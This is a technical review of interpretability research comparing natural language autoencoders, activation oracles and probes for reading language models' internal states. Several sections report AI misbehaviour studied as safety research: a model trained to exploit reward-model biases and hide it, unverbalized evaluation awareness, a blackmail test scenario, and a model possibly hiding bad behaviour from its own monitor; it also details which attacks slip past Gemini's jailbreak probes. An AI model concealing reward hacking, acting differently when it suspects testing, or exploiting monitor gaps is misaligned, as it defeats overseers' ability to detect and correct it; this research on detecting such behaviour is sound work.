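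The verbaliser and the reconstructor might also develop a private code, in which the order or choice of words carries information that a human reader misses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the explanations and measuring the drop in FVE. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French lowered FVE only a little, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but these changes also remove content. The results are evidence against a code in the wording, but the tests wouldn't detect a code in the content, such as a wrong name that the reconstructor has learned to interpret, because a paraphrase or translation would keep the name.

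### Editing an explanation

If an explanation describes something that the target model uses, then editing it should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results,

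Δ = R(edited) − R(original),

gives a direction to add to the target model's activation at the line break:

z′ = z + α‖z‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖.

At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding a direction that comes from the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit names no answer. The user asks for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers earn a reward, and Opus almost always gives an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting direction at a single token of the prompt. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random direction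 had less effect. This is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model relied on. However, the original behaviour changes with small details of the prompt, and it doesn't seem to occur at all through Anthropic's public interface.

### Causes that nobody had asked about

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers then counted the languages named in the explanations for five such conversations, each answered in a different language. The language of the eventual answer appeared in the explanations well before the answer began, while other foreign languages hardly appeared at all.

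This made Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect the training data. They later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They doubt they would have thought of the right question to ask an activation oracle, and training a probe would have required the same guess. This is probably the best argument for a readout that needs no question.

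In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. The researchers confirmed this by tracing the influence of sparse autoencoder entries on the answer.

They also used an auditing benchmark, in which an AI agent has to find out what is wrong with a model. The model was a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. One supposed bias was toward chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

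Agents with an NLA sometimes managed this without access to the model's training data, by talking to the model and reading the NLA's explanations. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The researchers had trained both tools on general text that didn't include the invented documents, although the NLA started as a copy of the model that had read them. When agents could search all the training data, the NLA raised their success rate further. It made no difference when they could search only the pretraining text, because they found the documents there almost at once. The NLA also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual biases.

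The benchmark was easier than a real audit in one respect, because earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network, and the researchers read activations from there. Descriptions from an NLA for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick, which is also a problem for activation oracles.

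NLAs can also describe what fine-tuning has changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave an NLA the difference between the activations of a model fine-tuned to keep a word secret and those of the original model. They recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested.

### Which claims to believe

NLA explanations contain many false statements. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 split explanations from the Opus 4.6 NLA into claims and compare each with the input text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, an explanation got the subject right but included a source that the text didn't mention. Most false claims were related to the text.

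Claims that appeared in the explanations for several of the last ten tokens were also more likely to be true. This is a useful rule, but the verbaliser could repeat a mistake because neighbouring activations are similar.

The reconstructor offers another check, since a claim that matches nothing in the activation shouldn't help to rebuild it. The researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured the increase in error. On average, deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, but the result for any single claim was too noisy to be of much use. All of these checks concern claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Claims about what the target model is thinking may be either more or less reliable.

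In Anthropic's tests, the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report worse results in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, they found that the input text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. In three NLAs that they trained themselves, unsupported claims and writing faults increased along with the FVE. Requiring the input to support each claim may be harsh for descriptions that are partly about what comes next, because a sensible prediction needn't follow from the input.

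Even so, the explanations contained enough information that another language model, given only an explanation, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. One example suggests how both results can be true. The text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but the last two surnames resemble "Grizzell", and such near misses may well help the reconstructor.

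Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding true claims directly, with a language model as the judge. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations contained fewer false claims, mainly because they became vague. Adding the reward only for a short final phase made the claims considerably more accurate without much loss of detail.

### What reconstruction rewards

Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method and published it in March 2026 as *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026). The decoder is first trained on LatentQA's questions and on predicting nearby tokens, instead of on summaries. Reinforcement learning then rewards it when a second model can recover the activation from its text. With Qwen3-8B as the target model, the recovered activations have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals.

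The descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But Chalnev warns that this mostly confirms that the round trip from activation to text and back works, not that the descriptions are good. For a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, for instance, the decoder described Sarah giving away marbles. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

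Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes on six yes/no tasks. A language model read each description and answered the question. These are the accuracies in percent, using the activation at the last token:

| Task | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| Gender of the person described | 81.0 | 61.3 |
| Sports news or not | 94.2 | 91.5 |
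| Past tense or not | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| Singular or plural | 96.2 | 88.5 |
| Language of the text | 99.5 | 50.7 |

The probes had training examples for each task, while the decoder wrote its text without knowing the question and had only 128 tokens to cover everything. Chalnev concludes that someone who knows the question in advance should train a probe.

The decoder can also earn a high reward by guessing the original text, which is called text inversion. The reconstructor comes from the target model, so it can process the guessed text and arrive at a similar activation. The Anthropic NLAs sometimes quote the input, but they can't copy all of it because the training texts are longer than the explanations. Copying a little may be enough, though. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the input, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. Their comparison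 NLA, which receives the activations at 12 neighbouring positions, reached about 0.8 and quoted 11 tokens in a row on average, while an ordinary NLA quoted about three.

Reconstruction can also fail to reward a description that is true and informative. For vectors of length 1,

‖z − u‖² = 2 − 2 z·u,

so the best guess u points in the direction of μ(s), the average of all activations that fit the explanation s. The expected error is then 2 − 2‖μ(s)‖. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but left and right cancel out, so μ(s) is zero and the error is still 2. The verbaliser gets nothing for saying it.

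Lek and colleagues use this example to motivate Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", knowing that the answer is horizontal now helps. On three models, the explanations remained about as useful, while the share of claims unsupported or contradicted by the text fell from 78–84% to 61–73%, which is still a majority.

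### Mathematics without written steps

Language models can solve some problems without writing down any steps. An explanation of the activation just before the answer might show how the model reached it. Hu and Greenblatt (June 2026) tested this in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, using the NLAs that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. They made the models answer about 900 competition problems immediately. Their answer to the title's question was "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

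The clearest results come from the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma and Llama each solved 45. The table shows how often the explanations contained each item, in percent:

| The explanation contains | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model's answer, among others or alone | 84 | 47 | 78 | 38 |
| the model's answer as the obvious candidate | 42 | 0 | 44 | 10 |
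| at least a hint of how it got there | 76 | 14 | 60 | 21 |
| something like a chain of reasoning | 16 | 1 | 16 | 0 |

In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The explanation included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. Explanations almost never showed why a wrong answer was wrong, which is where they would be most useful.

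Even in the good cases, the explanations may not describe the model's reasoning, because a verbaliser that can guess the problem and the answer could make up plausible steps between them. To test whether the reconstruction score rules this out, Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent explanations from the problem statement alone. The best of ten invented explanations produced as good a reconstruction as the verbaliser's explanation.

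The reconstructions were also too coarse for this purpose. Hu and Greenblatt varied the price in a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar buys. For all three models, the average activation across these variants was closer to the individual activations than the NLA's reconstructions were. Gemma's NLA captured some of the differences between prices, while Qwen's apparently captured none.

There may have been little reasoning to find. Hu and Greenblatt read a layer two thirds of the way through the network, and they note that the models may not have settled on an answer by then. This explanation fits Chalnev's arithmetic test less well, though that test used much simpler problems and a different decoder. After expressions such as "4 * 7 = ", a linear probe found the first digit of every two-digit answer, so the activation clearly held that information. But the decoder's descriptions contained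 the digit only 52% of the time and never gave the full answer.

More training of the same kind may not fix this. When Bazzani and Mossing applied an NLA to maths problems on Qwen3-8B, its explanations mentioned plausible solution methods more often early in training and then less often, even as reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that training replaces such details with others that contribute more to reconstruction.

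### What researchers still choose

Researchers still choose an NLA's layer, training text and starting summaries. The choice of layer also matters outside the auditing benchmark. On six models with secret words, Bazzani and Mossing's NLA recovered the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from the one it was trained on, so they built a version that reads 28 layers at once. That version did better on these models.

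The training text also limits what these methods can identify. Chalnev's decoder did no better than chance at identifying languages because all its training text was English. Adding text in other languages raised its accuracy from 50.7% to 78.5%. About 95% of the training text for the Claude NLAs was similar to pretraining data, and the rest came from conversations and other later training data.

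The explanations keep the format of the starting summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, through reinforcement learning. In July 2026, Zhang and Turner studied the effect of varying the starting point. According to Lek and colleagues, the resulting NLAs had similar reconstruction accuracy, but their explanations differed in plausibility. Different descriptions of the same activation can therefore achieve a good FVE, and which one an NLA produces depends partly on the instructions Opus received before training.

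NLAs take a lot of compute, so someone also has to choose which parts of a long text to explain. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, and each activation takes about 500 tokens to explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Turning explanations back into a yes/no answer

Explanations can suggest that a model suspects it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it has an opportunity to blackmail the engineer. In one run, the model declined and wrote nothing about a test, but an explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

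To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model judge whether each token's explanation showed evaluation awareness. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if at least one of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Evaluation awareness was hard to define because an explanation may describe a question as exam-like without implying that anyone is testing the model. Two of the researchers checked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

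The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The measure flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both about designing evaluations. These rates depend heavily on the rule for combining explanations. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, with independent errors, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

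The researchers had no way of knowing what the model believed, so they checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they added a vector for "being tested" to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, and the measure was equal or lower on all eleven than with the original prompts, though several of these differences were within the noise. This supports using the measure to compare conditions. The researchers caution that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

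They prefer this to asking the model afterwards, because the model might work out the answer only when asked, or might lie. But they acknowledge that a linear probe might work equally well. By this point they had the yes/no property and the examples on both sides that a probe needs. The vector they added to the activations came from comparing prompts that mentioned testing with matched prompts that didn't, so it could itself have served as a simple probe. Unlike the NLA, such a probe takes little enough compute to run on every token.

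## Known questions about a model's reasoning: probes compared with oracles

Whether a model suspects it is being tested is a yes/no question that researchers can pose in advance. Probes suit such questions well if researchers can get labels. In 2026, several groups compared probes with activation oracles on known questions, mostly about a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Oracles can take a new question without new labels, so these comparisons help show how much probes gain from labels.

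### Vague answers and invented details

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tests the released oracle for Qwen3-32B on ordinary reasoning, whereas earlier tests had mostly used models fine-tuned to keep secrets. The oracle was asked whether the model was uncertain, missing information or considering alternatives, and a language model judged 49.4% of its answers to be generic. A typical answer was "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any maths problem. More specific answers could be badly wrong. During a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

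Correct answers can also mislead, because the oracle may have reconstructed the nearby text and answered from that. Jakkli and colleagues therefore designed tests in which reconstructing the text wouldn't help. In one, the target model had to solve an arithmetic problem without written reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the answer from the activations just before the answer. The oracle repeatedly predicted 10 or 12, even when the answer was 138 or −8369.

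Another test used 25 pairs of puzzles, with one puzzle in each pair complete and the other lacking a necessary fact. The researchers read activations at 54 short phrases that were worded identically in both versions. The oracle reported missing information for 59% of the phrases in the complete puzzles and 57% in the incomplete ones, and it never named the missing fact.

The oracle did slightly better at explaining why a model was about to change course. At 2,300 such points, about 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about half of those remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could guess from the preceding text. The researchers then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases to give the model a different reason to change course. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight of them, but each time it repeated a word from just before the activations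 it was reading.

The oracle had some successes. When the researchers added a very weak "pirate" vector to the model's activations, the oracle detected it before any effect was visible in the text. It also picked the correct reason for a change of course from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given the same few tokens. However, this test had only 15 questions.

The oracle may also answer from its own knowledge. On topics that Chinese models censor, it did at least as well without activations as with them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of this work, recommends running an oracle without activations as a standard check.

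### Nine tasks with checkable labels

*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, March 2026) presents nine tasks that are hard to solve by reading the chain of thought. Most are yes/no questions, such as whether the model will stop reasoning soon, or whether it agreed with the user only because the user had stated an opinion.

The labels mostly come from running the model many times. For the first question, the researchers took part of a chain of thought from Qwen3-32B and generated 50 continuations. The label is "yes" if at least 45 finished reasoning after 20 to 60 tokens, and "no" if at least 45 were still reasoning after 200. They discarded cases that met neither condition. For the second, they collected 50 answers to a moral dilemma with the user's opinion in the prompt and 50 without it. If the opinion raised agreement by more than 30 percentage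 points, they labeled the answers that agreed as sycophantic.

They compared several kinds of probe with a classifier that uses only word frequencies and with GPT-5.2 reading the chain of thought. The main score is

(share of positive cases caught) × (share of negative cases correctly cleared).

Tossing a coin gives 0.25, and always answering "yes" gives 0.

Probes did far better than GPT-5.2 at predicting whether the reasoning would end soon, even when the probes were trained on other kinds of problem. GPT-5.2 was biased towards predicting that it would. With examples or thresholds from other problems, it made this prediction in over 90% of cases, although the reasoning ended soon in only half.

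In a sycophancy task, a linear probe scored 0.81 on new moral dilemmas, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.83 with a few examples. Both fell to about chance when the task changed to judging whether online comments were sarcastic. In a similar task where the prompt cited a Stanford professor's opinion, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 on familiar kinds of question and a linear probe scored 0.66. On a test of only 20 everyday physics questions, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to scored 0.67, and GPT-5.2 without examples scored 0.46.

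The probes' advantage doesn't come entirely from reading activations. Ivanova and colleagues point out that the trained methods had many labelled examples, 46,160 in the first task, while GPT-5.2 had a handful or none. The word-frequency classifier, which didn't use activations, was among the best methods on unfamiliar data. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (2026), a later version of the work, adds human reviewers, who often did no better than chance, and reports that no method was best on every task.

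### Training oracles on the same tasks

Bauer and colleagues expected to improve oracles by training them directly on these tasks. The resulting oracles quite consistently matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. This makes sense if a weighted sum of the activations is already enough to recover the answer, because a more powerful method then has little to add. The probes' scores on these tasks may also leave little room for improvement. Either way, the probe is preferable when the two perform equally well, because it needs less compute.

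Broader changes to the training worked better. To measure them, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of 11 tests covering areas including secret words, hidden numbers, sycophancy, vagueness and invented details. One test takes activations from identical words in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. If the oracle relies only on the words, its answers should be the same.

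After adjustment for guessing, the original training method scored 0.244 on AObench and the improved one scored 0.435. New questions about the model's reasoning alone raised the score to 0.310. The rest of the gain came from reading five neighbouring layers instead of one, training on text the target model had written, and inserting the activations more strongly. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal and those in ease of use as substantial.

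The researchers once trained a comparison model that received the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence, but if it held up, oracles would add little to monitoring based on reading the text. Oracles could still show which information is present in a particular activation.

### Why the measure changes the verdict

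On AObench's sycophancy task, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But its ROC AUC, which measures how well its scores rank the cases, was 0.83.

The score for each case is the difference between the oracle's preferences for the two answers:

s = logit(Yes) − logit(No).

A logit is the number that a model gives to a possible next token before the softmax. The oracle favours "Yes" when s is above 0, but researchers can choose another threshold. A lower threshold catches more sycophantic cases and also causes more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of cases caught against the share of false alarms for every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. It has a simpler meaning too:

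AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ · P(s₊ = s₋),

where s₊ is the score of a random sycophantic case and s₋ that of a random other case. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

Suppose two sycophantic cases score −1 and −2, and two others score −3 and −4. The oracle answers "No" all four times and is right half the time. But both sycophantic cases rank above both others, so the AUC is 1, and a threshold of −2.5 would classify all four correctly. Bauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in oracles based on Qwen, which often answer "No" regardless of the question.

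The AUC of 0.83 is good evidence that the oracle's output contains information about sycophancy, but it is of little use to someone who asks one question about one activation and gets the answer "No". Labelled examples would help set a better threshold, though someone with enough of them could train a probe instead.

Bauer and colleagues attribute the poor sycophancy result of Jakkli and colleagues largely to this bias towards "No". This can't be the full explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC of 0.60 when the oracle read the whole response. They used only ten prompts with the user's opinion and ten without, so chance may account for much of the difference. A probe reached 0.77 in their test, but they measured it on its own training examples, which probably inflates the figure.

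A high AUC doesn't show what a probe or an oracle has detected. Ivanova and colleagues found that sycophantic answers tend to occur when the model is unsure. Uncertainty alone gave an AUC of 0.83, so a probe or an oracle could do well by detecting that uncertainty.

A method can also rank examples well but classify them badly because its threshold is wrong. On the sarcasm task, AUCs held up better than the main scores, which suggests that thresholds chosen on moral dilemmas didn't suit the new data. This problem affects probes as much as oracles.

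The number of activations given to the oracle also matters. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to change course, its answers scored an average of 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20 activations, it did as well as Qwen3-8B did when answering the same question from the full text.

Coverage also matters when researchers keep only the answers that recur in repeated attempts. On Bauer and colleagues' secret-word task, 94.3% of the answers that passed this filter were right, but this method gave a correct answer in only about 18% of all cases.

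### Words that an oracle doesn't report

A probe can sometimes find a word that an oracle fails to name, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* shows. Each target model hid one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". When the target models gave hints about their word and had been trained only on this game, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word, and only 35% for those trained on a model with the same hidden word.

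The gap depends on the word rather than the model. The researchers trained another model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Removing the fine-tuning from some of the oracle's middle layers partly restored the missing word.

Linear probes on the target models identified the secret word almost perfectly, even when the conversation had nothing to do with the game. However, the same fine-tuned models appeared in both the training and test data, so the probes may have been detecting which model it was rather than its secret word. The probes also had only a short list of possible labels.

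This experiment suggests that training an oracle on an earlier, unaffected version of the model, if one exists, works better than training it on the suspicious model itself, though an auditor might expect the opposite. The experiment used a single base model and artificial secrets, so it is unclear how often this difference occurs in practice.

### A model with hidden evaluation awareness

A probe can fail on a known question if its labels measure something slightly different. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to reveal, without writing about it, when it recognises an evaluation. They trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most mentions of evaluation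 and the symbol from its written reasoning.

Every response can be labeled by whether it contains the symbol. With a system prompt that identified the model as one of this family, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a standard knowledge test, and in 14.8% of answers to ordinary chats. Adding a statement that this was not an evaluation lowered the rate to below 1% on every dataset. The symbol's appearance depends mostly on signs of a test question, such as a fixed answer format. It doesn't track the original model's remarks that someone might be testing its intentions, so it covers only one kind of evaluation awareness.

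Donnelly and colleagues compared ten linear probes, 22 readouts based on the Jacobian lens, and an activation oracle. The oracle had to say whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. These are the AUCs for predicting the symbol from the activation just before the model starts to reason, using the best version of each method:

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Oracle |
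|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats (WildChat) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning tasks (BBH) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

None of the methods is reliable. The BBH results are also hard to interpret, because the first word of the prompt alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Picking the best of many versions makes all three methods look better than they are.

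The researchers trained the probes on the original model without labels from the symbol, either by comparing prompts about evaluation with prompts about deployment or by using chains of thought that mentioned a test. The table therefore shows how well these substitute labels transfer to hidden awareness, not how well a probe would do with the right labels, which researchers don't have for an ordinary model. Training a probe on the symbol might not solve this either, since the probe could learn to predict the symbol itself.

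A direction can influence a behaviour without detecting it well. One of the weaker detectors had a median AUC of 0.485, but adding its direction to the activations raised the rate of the symbol from 5.0% to 40.8% on one set of harmful requests.

### Probes in deployed models

Developers have the strongest reason to use probes when they need to check every message. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. Gemini already computes the activations to answer the user, so the only added cost is running the small probe. They estimate that this costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check the prompt.

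An ordinary linear probe was not good enough. It averages a score over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) · Σⱼ w·zⱼ.

If an attack takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it contributes about 0.01% of the average. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests first passes each activation through a small MLP. It then takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so a short attack can stand out. These are the error rates in percent:

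| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| Missed short attacks | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
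| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is better than the selected probe at recognising an attack that develops over several turns or is hidden in a story, but the probe is better at finding one in a very long prompt. The probe was trained only on short prompts. Training another kind of probe on long prompts as well gave a similar overall error but cost 22 times as much.

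When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate means that most alarms are false. If 100 of every million requests were attacks, then at the rates for short requests, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and also flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. AUC can hide this problem because it covers all thresholds, including many that no developer could use.

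One solution is to add a second check. Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Flash. On their weighted measure, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though these error figures are highly uncertain. The combination doesn't protect much against attackers who keep adapting their prompts.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports similar results for Claude Sonnet 4. With each detector set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, a linear probe on activations from all layers stopped almost as many attacks as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The errors of a probe and a separate classifier were also more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which makes a probe and a classifier a good combination.

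Tillman and Mossing raise another advantage of probes. A language model that monitors itself might recognise the monitoring prompt and hide its own bad behaviour. A probe avoids this risk because it uses activations that already exist and adds no prompt. They think current models don't have this problem yet.

### From a description to a probe

Researchers must choose a question before they can train a probe to answer it. Bauer and colleagues think oracles are best for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model changed course. Researchers could therefore read an oracle's descriptions of a few activations, turn a recurring theme into a yes/no question, and train a probe to answer it on many inputs.

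Claude's unexpected replies in Russian are a good candidate for a probe. Natural language autoencoder explanations suggested that the model had settled on a language before it began to answer. A researcher could train a probe to predict whether the reply will be in a different language from the user's message. Software can identify the language of each reply, so labeling would take almost no effort, and the probe could then check every conversation.

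Evaluation awareness is harder to probe for, because an ordinary model's behaviour doesn't provide clear labels. Using an oracle's answers as labels would be risky, because a probe trained on them could copy the oracle's bias towards "No" or its failure to report a particular word. Labels from repeated runs of the model, like those in Ivanova and colleagues' tasks, avoid this problem.

The probe also needs a test on a different kind of data, with the threshold fixed beforehand. If it fails, the description may have been false, but the failure could also come from the labels or the choice of layer. If it succeeds, a simple text classifier should be given the same test, since classifiers using only word frequencies did surprisingly well on the reasoning tasks.

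Researchers have good evidence for some of these steps, but they don't yet know whether the full sequence finds more problems than reading the text. The order can also be reversed, as in the Gemini system, where a probe selects the uncertain cases for a slower check. An oracle could help with that check when the text doesn't explain why the probe responded, although the oracle's answer would need checking too.
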